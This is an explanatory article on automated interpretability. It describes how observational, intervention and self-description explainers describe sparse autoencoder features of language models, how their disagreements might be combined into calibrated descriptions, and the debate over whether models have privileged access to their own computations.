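# Combining disagreeing automated explainers into calibrated descriptions of model features

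## What are features, and why ask several explainers to describe them?

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe the internal parts of other language models in plain words. A large model has millions of these parts, and researchers want to know what each one responds to and what it does. Several methods now produce such descriptions, but they often contradict each other about the same part. Decades ago, statisticians had a similar problem with human labellers who disagreed, so they built statistical models that estimate how much to trust each labeller even when nobody knows the right labels. It is an open question whether those statistical models would also work for automated describers.

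### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it has a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model that interpretability researchers often use, each list has 3,584 entries.

Entries mostly don't stand for one thing each, such as "French" or "legal text". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reports that a single entry often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than its lists have entries, so the concepts have to share entries. This is still a hypothesis for large models, and the survey cites work in which entries with mixed meanings arose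 even though there was no shortage of room.

Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions as well as in single units. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries of a list, and researchers can measure how strongly a given activation contains it. A *feature* is a direction or unit inside a model whose activation researchers treat as standing for something.

The most widely used tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) defines an autoencoder as a network trained to reproduce its own input, with an encoder that converts the input into an internal code and a decoder that converts the code back. An SAE does this to a language model's activations. Its code is much longer than the list of activations, but only a few entries can be nonzero at any moment. Each entry in the code is one feature.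 In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked with an SAE that converts the 3,584 activations at one layer of Gemma-2-9B into 16,384 features. Typically fewer than 1% of an SAE's features are active on a given input, or fewer than about 160 in this case. The SAE also stores a direction for each feature. Adding up the directions of the active features, each scaled by the feature's strength, approximately reproduces the original activations.

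Training rewards the SAE for accurate reconstruction and for sparsity. It doesn't specify which concepts to find, so the features are labelled only by index number, and some may match no concept that a person would recognise. Others have an obvious theme. Kim and colleagues give the example of one feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that is active on the misspellings "freind", "adress" and "recieve".

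*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case. One feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Artificially increasing its activation shifts the model's output towards words about war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two, but someone who saw only the inputs or only the outputs would have little reason to guess the other.

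### From a numbered feature to a description

A *description* is a short written account of what a feature responds to or does. People can write good ones, but describing every feature by hand would take too long. Kim and colleagues report that an SAE usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and that studies relying on manual inspection typically look at around a hundred. At five minutes per feature, one person would need about 1,365 hours, or about eight months of full-time work, to describe every feature in the smaller SAE, which covers only one layer of one model. The larger one would take more than ten years. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the total across a whole model commonly ranges from a hundred thousand to ten million features.

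So researchers use language models to describe features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source pipeline that follows the standard order of steps.

In the first step of the pipeline, Paulo and colleagues collected evidence by running ten million tokens of text through the models under study and recording where each feature was active. Even a sample this large provided little or no evidence for some features. In one SAE with 131,000 features, an average of 15% of the features in each layer were never active, and about 30% were active no more than 200 times.

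The *explainer* is the automated method that writes the description, usually using a language model. In this pipeline it was Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. For each feature, it received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and wrote a short account of what the excerpts had in common. For the business-and-war feature, such an explainer would receive passages about rival firms and competing offers, and might write "competition between companies". Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

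Finally, the *scorer* is the model or rule that tests a description against the feature's behaviour. In one common test, a language model receives the description and a mix of excerpts, and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. If the description is vague or mistaken, the scorer does little better than guessing. For this feature, "competition between companies" would probably do well. "War" would probably do badly, because the scorer would pick out reports of battles, while the feature is mostly active on business pages. The test measures what triggers a feature, but not what the feature does afterwards.

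Kim and colleagues describe a further weakness, a self-referential loop in which language models both write and grade the descriptions, with very little human checking. In their own study, the same Llama model served as the scorer and as one of the explainers. They argue, reasonably, that sorting excerpts leaves less room for favouritism than an open-ended quality rating would. But this does not solve the deeper problem that SAE features have no official list of meanings to check the results against.

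### Three families of explainer

Explainers differ most in the evidence they receive.

*Observational explainers* read texts on which the feature is active and describe what the texts share. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline mainly uses this approach, which also produced many of the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features.

*Intervention explainers* change a feature's activation and measure the effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues hold the feature at a high value while the model processes random passages, then have a language model write a description from the tokens whose scores changed most.

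A *self-description explainer* is the studied model itself, or a tuned copy of it, which is given the feature or an activation as input and asked what it means. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) inserts the feature's direction where a word would normally enter the model, while *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds it to the activations of a deeper layer.

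The first family of explainers would describe the business-and-war feature as business competition, and the second would describe it as war. The third family's description is harder to predict. Li and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both tuned their models on existing Neuronpedia descriptions, which mostly concern what activates a feature. A self-description explainer tuned this way would probably lean towards business, even though it was never given a business text in connection with this feature.

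The choice of description matters in practice. Barez and colleagues describe a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model that starts by using automated descriptions to help find features associated with the unwanted concept. If the catalogue held only the observational description, someone searching it for "war" would miss a feature that pushes the model towards that subject. Someone with only the intervention description would expect the feature to be active in military history and would be surprised to find it active in a report on supermarket prices.

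Such mismatches are common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 100 features and compared by hand a description based on activating texts with one based on the words the feature promotes. They judged the two similar for 41% of the features and unrelated for 13%. In the rest, the descriptions covered complementary aspects, or one was a more general version of the other. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found less overlap in *From Input to Output*, where 70.7% of 215 features responded to one meaning and promoted another. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because the teams used different categories and gathered their evidence about outputs differently. But both samples contained only features whose descriptions had passed input-side and output-side tests, so bad descriptions cannot account for most of the mismatch.

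Explainers in the same family also disagree, and different evidence is a weaker explanation for that disagreement. Kim and colleagues collected descriptions from three language models, which all worked from activating texts, though not from identical selections. They write that different explainers have different assumptions and linguistic habits and often contradict each other about the same feature. Meng and colleagues found the observational descriptions on Neuronpedia so uneven in reliability that they filtered them before using them as training data. A user who has three conflicting descriptions and no known correct one to check them against needs a principled way to decide how much to believe each.

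### Treating explainers as a crowd

Combining several explainers has a precedent in crowdsourcing. Organisations that need labels for many images or documents often pay several workers to label each item, since some workers are careless and there are no correct labels to check them against. Majority voting is the simplest way to combine the labels, but it gives careless workers as much weight as careful ones. Statistical models, such as the classic Dawid–Skene model of 1979, use the pattern of agreement across all the items. A worker who often disagrees with labels that the others agree on is probably unreliable, so the model gives that worker's labels less weight on items where the workers are split.

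The proposal examined here is to treat explainers like the workers, as fallible annotators, and features as the items they label. Explainers produce free text, so somebody first has to turn their output into votes, which are discrete judgments that can be compared. In the running example, a vote might be a yes or no answer to "Is this feature active on text about business competition?"

Kim and colleagues borrow a method from qualitative social research, where several people, called coders, interpret the same interview or document and their agreement counts as a sign of reliability. Their system treats each of three explainers as an independent coder, groups similar phrases from the three descriptions, and shows a human expert how much the explainers agree. However, it gives the explainers equal weight and does not estimate how often each one is right, which the crowdsourcing models would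 do.

The analogy has at least two weak points. First, a photograph of a cat has one correct label, but the business-and-war feature has two accurate descriptions, and a careless vote between them would wrongly count one as an error. Second, crowd workers are separate people, while explainers may contain the same language model, read the same texts or, like the self-description models above, learn from one another's output. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among explainers may reflect shared biases, which is why their system also displays the scorers' results.

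If the transfer worked in spite of this, it would provide an estimate of each explainer's reliability, such as how often it names a trigger that the feature does not have. It would also flag descriptions that are probably wrong, so that people could use their limited time to check those. Finally, it would give every description a probability of being right. For example, "competition between companies" might have a 90% chance of being right about what triggers the feature and "war" a 10% chance, with the figures roughly reversed for what the feature promotes. "Right" here has to mean that the description passes a stated test, because there is no other standard.

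Such probabilities are useful only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often the descriptions turn out to be right. If a method is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 descriptions to which it gives a probability of 80% are right. If only 60 are, the method is overconfident, and anyone who relied on it has accepted twice as many wrong descriptions as expected. Barez and colleagues include calibration in their proposed safeguards for automated interpretability, along with published error rates and human review whenever repeated runs or different explainers give inconsistent answers. Calibration alone is not enough, though. If 70% of the descriptions in a catalogue are right, a method that gave every one a probability of 70% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the wrong ones.

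## How do observational and intervention explainers work, and where do they go wrong?

Each kind of evidence about a feature leaves something out, so explainers tend to err in fairly predictable directions. This applies to observational and intervention explainers, and also to vocabulary projection, a method that needs less computation and uses only the model's weights. A statistical model that weighs explainers against each other would have to account for the direction in which each one tends to err.

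### Describing a feature from the texts that activate it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the basic method by using OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller OpenAI model. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, so it counts as a feature even without an SAE. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), outlines the procedure, in which the explainer reads a sequence of tokens with the neuron's activation on each one. A prompt that Gur-Arieh and colleagues later used lists tokens with activations from 0 to 10. In its worked example, the high values fall on parts of "escaping" and "disappearing", and the sample answer is that the neuron detects present-tense verbs ending in "ing".

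The early results were modest. GPT-4 scored each explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activations. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, roughly one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also acknowledged two weaknesses that later methods inherited. The explanations describe a correlation, so they may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, and they leave out the neuron's downstream effects. For instance, a neuron that is active on full stops might make a capital letter more likely next or keep count of sentences. Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same explanations and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal efficacy.

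Current pipelines keep this outline. They draw evidence from a fixed corpus of text and show the explainer only a small selection of passages for each feature. Liu and colleagues report that Neuronpedia's examples for Gemma-2-2B come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens.

The passages an explainer reads affect how broad its description is. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations were often concise and accurate for those passages but did not cover the feature's weaker activations. Sampling evenly from every tenth of the activation range sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be meaningful. Suppose the strongest passages for the business-and-war feature all concern hostile takeovers. An explainer that reads only those would write "hostile takeovers". If it also reads weakly activating passages about price comparisons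 and league tables, it might write "comparisons between things".

Many researchers compromise by combining the strongest examples with examples from across the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the range. No mixture is obviously correct, because a feature's strong and weak activations may concern different things. Vague descriptions are also a problem, because they fit many features at once. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* calculates that the average description supplies only 70% of the information needed to tell its feature apart from the others.

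A second bias comes from the corpus, because an explainer cannot name a trigger that is missing from its examples. When Paulo and colleagues switched to a corpus closer to the training data of their large Gemma SAE, the share of features that were never active fell from 15% to 1%. Features that are active on both corpora can still get misleading descriptions. Liu and colleagues examined a feature with 45 examples on Neuronpedia, most of them dominated by the English word "the". When they fed the model nearly every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, 22 tokens activated the feature, none of which appeared in the examples. They included the Italian "nel", "nella" and "nei", which all mean "in the", and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. An explainer that read only the examples could reasonably have written "the word 'the'", and any other explainer reading them would probably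 have agreed.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tested these influences separately. It compared descriptions of the same features based on four corpora, ranging from text like the SAE's training data to GitHub code. It also compared different random samples of examples from one corpus, and two explainer models. It concluded that such pipeline choices account for most of the variation in automated interpretability scores.

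The length of the excerpts also matters. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text, because it used short excerpts.

Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their triggers. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that makes Gemma-2-9B produce words about reputation. It is active wherever such words are likely to come next, and those passages have no simple property in common. An explainer working from the inputs would have to work out what each passage was leading up to, while one working from the outputs would only have to notice that the words concern reputation.

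### Reading the output side from the weights

A language model's final step turns its last list of activations into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next. The unembedding matrix, W_U, does this conversion and has one row for each token. Vocabulary projection applies the same step directly to a feature's direction, v:

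w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model performs just before the unembedding. The result, w, contains one number per token, or about 256,000 for Gemma-2-2B. A token's number is high if its row of W_U points in nearly the same direction as the feature, and strongly negative if it points the opposite way. For the business-and-war feature, words such as "war" would be near the top. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to summarize their theme in one sentence.

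Projection concerns the output, but it isn't an intervention, because it doesn't change the feature's activation or even run the model. It treats the feature's direction as if it reached the final step unaltered, when every later layer can transform it, cancel it or use it for something else. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore call the method correlative, and its descriptions are predictions about what the feature would do.

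In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured how often projection gives a readable result. Their test required a feature's top ten tokens to be similar in spelling and in meaning, and its effect to be concentrated on a few tokens. On average, only 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed. The exact shares depend on their thresholds, and the spelling requirement is strict, since words with related meanings, such as "war" and "battle", can be spelled very differently. Even so, many features probably have no clear theme in their projected tokens. The explainer still describes these features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instruct it to write a specific sentence, avoid generic answers and disregard noise, and they give it no option to report that there is no theme. This biases projection towards finding themes that may not exist.

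When the tokens form a clear group, projection usually predicts the effect correctly. Liu and Deng took 100 features per layer that had passed the test, removed each one from the model's activations on a text where it was active, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. They compared this with the effect of removing a feature of similar size that had failed the test. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

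Projection's accuracy also depends on layer depth. Liu and colleagues observe that in early layers the projected tokens often resemble the tokens that activate the feature, so the method presents the feature's trigger as its effect. Liu and Deng's results suggest that this happens because Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to convert tokens into activations at the start and activations into tokens at the end. An early feature that detects the word "freezer" will have a direction close to that word's entry in the matrix, so projecting it returns "freezer" regardless of the feature's effect on later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which uses separate matrices for the two conversions, almost no early-layer features passed Liu and Deng's test, compared with over 50% in the last layer. Early-layer projections in Llama would therefore be noise rather than restatements of the trigger.

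An echo is a particular problem for methods that count votes among explainers. If projection and an observational explainer both return "freezer" for an early feature, both descriptions may be about the input, so their agreement may not mean that evidence about inputs and evidence about outputs have converged.

### Changing the feature and recording the output

TokenChange, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' intervention method, runs the whole model. The steps are as follows:

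1. Take 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, run them through the model, and record the logit of every token in the vocabulary at every position.
2. Clamp the feature, which means holding its activation at a fixed high value, and run the same passages again.
3. For each token t, calculate the average change, Δ(t) = mean of [logit of t with the feature clamped − logit of t without clamping], over all passages and positions.
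4. Give the explainer the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most, and ask it for a description.

Because the later layers also run, Δ(t) includes whatever they do with the feature. This makes it causal evidence, but about an artificial situation. An SAE feature is normally inactive on most text, while TokenChange forces it to be highly active everywhere, including in unrelated passages. The resulting description covers what the feature does when it is forced on, which may differ from what it normally does.

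The strength of the clamp also matters. An overly strong clamp makes features look simpler and more powerful than they are, while noise can swamp the effect of one that is too weak. Paulo and colleagues point out that a strong enough intervention is trivial to interpret, because it makes the model produce the same output regardless of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw this with a feature for purchasing. The model wrote about buying property at moderate strength, but kept repeating the word "purchase" at a higher strength. Liu and colleagues report that repetition dominated Gemma-2-2B's output once they turned features up to at least three times their reference strength.

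Researchers deal with this by fixing the size of the effect instead of the activation. They adjust the clamp until the KL divergence, a measure of how far the clamped model's next-token probabilities are from the normal ones, reaches a set value. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used values of 0.25 and 0.5 in their tests, after finding that higher values produced text that "did not reflect probable model behavior".

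TokenChange and projection share some further limits. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not separate the concepts that a feature promotes from those it suppresses, so a description that mentions war could belong to a feature that makes words about war less likely. Both methods also depend on the vocabulary, so they may miss the function of a feature that favours no particular word, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text.

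Liu and Deng found a large class of such features. In transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, attention controls which earlier tokens each position draws information from. Some features mainly affect attention in the next layer. When Liu and Deng removed features they expected to direct a position's attention, the attention pattern typically changed at least 43 times as much as when they removed comparable features. Such a feature may help the model copy a name in one passage and close a bracket in another. Averaging logit changes over random passages would probably cancel out most of these effects, and the explainer would have to write its description from the remaining noise.

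Single tokens can fail on the input side too. Liu and colleagues found a feature that no token activated on its own. When they placed the word "Despite" before each token, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness", "flawless" and "manageable". The trigger is a combination, something like a concession followed by a good quality, which no list of words would express.

The output methods need far less computation than methods that use activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing a set of Gemma-2-2B features from activating examples takes about 140 times as much computation as projection and 390 times as much as TokenChange, even with a small corpus. The output methods can also describe features for which a corpus contains no examples. In one experiment, the team wrote test inputs for 1,850 features that had never been active in Neuronpedia's data, based on the words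 that projection and TokenChange had identified. These inputs activated 62% of one type of feature and 9% of another. Most of the successes came from a single token placed after the start-of-text marker, which does not resemble natural writing. The experiment shows that many of these features can become active, but it is weaker evidence that they have a meaningful role.

### How the methods compare

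Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran their main comparison of the three methods on 12,160 features from four models: 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1-8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, plus 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. Some of the SAEs read the residual stream, the activations that every layer adds to. Others read the output of a layer's MLP, which processes each position separately. GPT-4o mini wrote the new descriptions for all three methods, so the differences between methods come mainly from the evidence each one uses.

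The team tested every description in two ways. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five.

For the output test, the studied model continued three short openings, such as "I think", with the feature clamped at four levels, two positive and two negative, which gave 12 short texts. The team produced two more sets of 12 by clamping a different random feature for each. A judge, again GPT-4o mini, had to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

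The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input test first. In the "evidence pooled" column, one explainer received the evidence from all three methods and wrote a single description. In the "descriptions joined" column, the team placed the three finished descriptions one after another.

| Features | Activating examples | Projection | TokenChange | Evidence pooled | Descriptions joined |
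|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

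Activating examples beat both output methods on the input test for every type of feature. The output methods generally did better on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the margins were often as large as 15 to 30 points, but their tables show margins of that size only on the input test. On the output test, the better output method never beat activating examples by more than 9 points, and on Llama's residual stream, activating examples matched TokenChange and beat projection. There is therefore strong evidence that activating examples are better for describing triggers, but the evidence that output methods are better for describing effects is more mixed.

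For the MLP features in Gemma, descriptions from activating examples passed the output test 35.1% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so they carried almost no usable information about what those features do. The neurons' high scores on the input test probably overstate how good their descriptions are. Neurons have some activation on almost any text, so a wrong description would pass about half the time by luck. A wrong description of an SAE feature usually leaves the feature inactive on all ten sentences, which counts as a failure.

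On Gemma-2, combining methods beat the best single method by roughly 6 to 10 points on both tests. Pooling the evidence was generally better for inputs, and joining the descriptions was better for outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also had a language model merge the three descriptions into one coherent summary, which consistently did worse. They do not explain why, but a likely reason is that a smooth summary drops details that only one method found, which could happen in any scheme that reduces several descriptions to one.

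The tests on Llama neurons also included descriptions from Transluce, a research organisation that generates several candidates from activating examples and keeps the one that best predicts the activations. This method still relies only on activations, which don't show how a neuron affects the model's output. Compared with a single attempt, it raised the input score from 85.6% to 89.8%, but the output score only from 36.9% to 39.0%.

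Six graduate students who rated descriptions of 100 SAE features broadly agreed with the automated tests. They preferred descriptions based on activating examples for inputs, projection for outputs, and pooled evidence for both, although projection's advantage on outputs was smaller than expected. They may have favoured activating examples on inputs because they judged the descriptions against the same data that the explainer had used.

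The team's hand comparison of 100 features shows how descriptions of the same feature relate to each other, which the scores do not show. The team compared descriptions from activating examples with those from projection, and left out TokenChange because its descriptions were often similar to projection's. The team judged the two descriptions similar in 41% of cases, including a feature for storytelling genres such as horror and fantasy. In 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that together gave a fuller picture. For one such feature, one description gave political events and milestones, and the other gave days, weeks and months. In another 23%, projection gave a more general version of the same idea, such as birdwatching and ornithology for a feature that was active on information about bird species. The descriptions in the other 13% had no clear connection. For one of these features,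 activating examples gave notable locations and organisations, while projection gave self-reflection and purpose. Whether such pairs conflict depends on what question each description answers.

These results suggest that an explainer needs separate reliability scores for triggers and for effects, and probably for different parts of the model, instead of one overall score. Projection, for example, passed the input test for 50% of Gemma's residual-stream features but only 21% of its MLP features, and its output descriptions were worse in early layers than in late ones.

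### An agent that looks for both ends

Liu and colleagues built DAFI, a system that collects both kinds of evidence itself instead of combining finished descriptions. DAFI is an agent, a language model that uses tools and chooses its next step based on the results. For every feature, it writes one description of the triggers, another of the effects, and a functional description that connects the two. For example, one feature is active on text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia.

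DAFI scores each part separately. To test the triggers, it generates sentences that should activate the feature and closely related sentences that should not. The input score combines the success rates on the two groups in a way that penalises a low rate on either, so a description cannot score well by being broad. To test the effects, DAFI amplifies the feature in passages where it is already active. This avoids a problem with TokenChange, which forces features on in irrelevant text. The output score is the share of the upward logit movement that the description covers, minus a penalty for suppressed tokens that it covers. A language model rates the functional description from 1 to 5. When a part scores too low, the agent rewrites it or gathers more evidence, for up to ten rounds.

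One feature failed all three tests at first because its description mixed the ideas of adding and supplements. After five rounds, DAFI had narrowed the description to words in several languages for adding something, such as "append" and "bolt on", and explicitly excluded "extra" and "supplementary". The new description had a perfect input score and an output score of 0.93.

Across 250 Gemma-2-2B features, the share that passed all three tests rose from 8% for first drafts to 80% after revision. On a subset of 100 features, DAFI scored 91.4% on inputs, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent that describes only triggers. On outputs, DAFI scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. The output gap was widest in the earliest layer, where DAFI scored 64% and TokenChange 11%. DAFI also stored notes on successful revisions, and after it had worked on 120 features, its pass rate on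 50 other features rose from 58% to 92%.

To reach this quality, DAFI used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, roughly 157 times as many as TokenChange. That is practical for a few hundred important features but not for millions.

The comparison also favours DAFI in two ways. First, its agent revises descriptions using the same scores that the researchers report and keeps the best round, while TokenChange gets one attempt and no feedback. Second, the output score concerns passages where the feature is already active, while TokenChange draws its evidence from random passages. Liu and colleagues checked for favouritism by having a second language model regrade the results. It agreed with 87% of the pass decisions on outputs and 80% of those on functional descriptions. In a blind review of 40 functional descriptions, two of the researchers agreed with the system's pass decisions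 95% and 92.5% of the time. These checks make it less likely that the judge was biased, but DAFI still has the advantage of revising towards a known test.

The pass rate is also sensitive to the threshold. When Liu and colleagues required success rates of 90% instead of 80% on both groups of test sentences, the share of features passing all the criteria fell from 80% to 49.6%. When they required the top functional rating of 5 instead of 4, it fell to 16.4%.

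## How far can a model describe its own features?

DAFI takes a lot of compute because it collects new evidence about every feature. A self-description explainer works from the feature's direction alone, so once it exists, it only has to generate one short piece of text for each description. The risk is that a language model will answer almost any question fluently, so a fluent description may not come from the direction at all.

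### Putting a vector where a word should be

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) inserted activations into a model that had not been trained to interpret them. Chat models can already summarise a passage in their prompt, so the researchers wrote a prompt with placeholder tokens where the passage would be, followed by a request to summarise the message. They ran it through Meta's open-weight LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and, at the third layer, replaced the placeholders' activations with the activation they wanted to interpret. The remaining layers then processed that activation as if it were the message.

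This can work only if different layers represent information in similar ways, since the inserted activation may come from a much later layer. Chen and colleagues tested it on short stories from a text-based game. The model had to choose between two possible states of an object, and it was right 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer. Guessing would be right about half the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, did about as well as the model when trained on 100 examples.

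Free descriptions raise another problem, because the model tends to continue its own sentences. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained all of that or only "Mount Everest". Chen and colleagues therefore gave each word a relevancy score:

relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation inserted) − P(word | prompt, earlier words, nothing inserted)

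If a word would have been just as likely without the activation, its score is close to zero, which suggests that the word came from the model's habits.

SelfIE was designed to interpret a whole activation at one token of one text, and most later work on self-description does the same. A researcher can compare such a description with the text that produced the activation, but a description of a feature has to hold for every text on which the feature is active. Given one activation from a business article, an explainer might correctly write "two airlines are cutting fares", but that would cover little of what the business-and-war feature responds to. Success at describing activations is therefore only indirect evidence that a model can describe its features.

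### Tuning explainers on existing descriptions

Li and colleagues tested features directly, using Llama-3.1-8B as the target model and SAEs with 131,000 features per layer. They tuned a copy of the target on Neuronpedia descriptions, then tuned several different models in the same way. If a model's activations had a different format from the target's, they added a projection, a learned matrix that converts the target's vectors into that model's format.

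The team held back 1,550 features for testing. A language model judged how similar each new description was to the one on Neuronpedia. Another language model, the simulator, used the new description to predict where the feature would be active, and the team measured the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. They also applied the simulator test to two kinds of vector that were not in the training data: full activations from web text, and differences between the activations of paired sentences.

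For comparison, a nearest-neighbour method copied the description of the most similar training feature. The team also ran SelfIE at five strengths and counted only the best result, so SelfIE's scores are upper bounds. All scores in the table are multiplied by 100, with standard errors of about one point or less.

| Explainer | Features: similarity to Neuronpedia | Features: simulator | Full activations: simulator | Activation differences: simulator |
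|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
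| SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia descriptions | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

Tuning helps with features. The tuned target scored 76.2 for similarity, compared with 40.1 for SelfIE, and did much better than copying from the nearest neighbour. Qwen3-8B was only six points behind on features. On full activations, however, it scored 21.1 against the target's 49.7, which is worse than both the nearest-neighbour method and untrained SelfIE. Qwen had apparently learned to translate the kind of vector it was trained on without learning much about the target's activations in general.

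Self-description also needed less training data. With 1,024 training features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, the tuned target reached 71% of its final similarity score, while Qwen reached 35%.

The similarity score measures agreement with Neuronpedia's descriptions, which are often wrong. Li and colleagues read 100 outputs that had scored zero and attributed only about 27% of them to the explainer's mistakes, about 44% to poor Neuronpedia descriptions, 18% to features that are active too rarely to characterise, and 11% to the judge. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia's description was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", while the tuned explainer correctly described the feature as concerning comparisons or contrasts. The review could not detect mistakes that the explainer had learned from Neuronpedia,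 because those get high scores.

The same approach can also train a model to predict the effects of changing an activation. In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced one of Qwen3-8B's activations on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether Qwen's answer would change and, if so, to what. A tuned Qwen was exactly right about itself 64% of the time, compared with 54% for a tuned Llama-3.1-8B and 5% for an untuned Qwen. These predictions concern particular sentences, so they do not show that a model could describe a feature's effects across many texts.

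### The dispute over privileged access

Li and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for their version of the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain the same computations. Barez and colleagues state a stronger version, in which a model that interprets itself can reach internal variables that outsiders could not reliably recover from its behaviour.

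Some of Li and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation. The team proposes that the similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one explains the other. Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, explained Llama-3.1-8B's features and activations about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. The larger Llama-3.1-70B did badly with a random projection, but its scores rose from 63.9 to 74.1 on features and from 12.6 to 33.8 on full activations when they first trained the projection to match the two models' activations on the same text.

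Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that similarity explains the advantage without introspection. A model already computes in its own representational space, whereas a different model has to learn how the target's vectors correspond to its own. In their view, a report is strong evidence of introspection only if it depends on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain, and comes from an internal representation *about* another internal state. Using internal states is not enough, because every computation in a language model does that, including deciding whether a film review is positive.

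Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that other researchers had presented as evidence of introspection. In the first, models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels used to define the task, so that the result no longer tracked the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

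In the second experiment, models had to detect whether someone had added a concept's direction to their activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B did this with some success. But they also reported tampering when the prompt only told them to be obsessed with a concept, so they may have been detecting anything unusual. Both experiments used models without special tuning, so neither experiment directly tests Li and colleagues' explainers.

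Other evidence is also mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) both discuss earlier work in which similarity between models largely explained a model's advantage at predicting itself. The first paper still holds that models have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but it does not treat the advantage as proof of explicit self-awareness. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) than that of other models.

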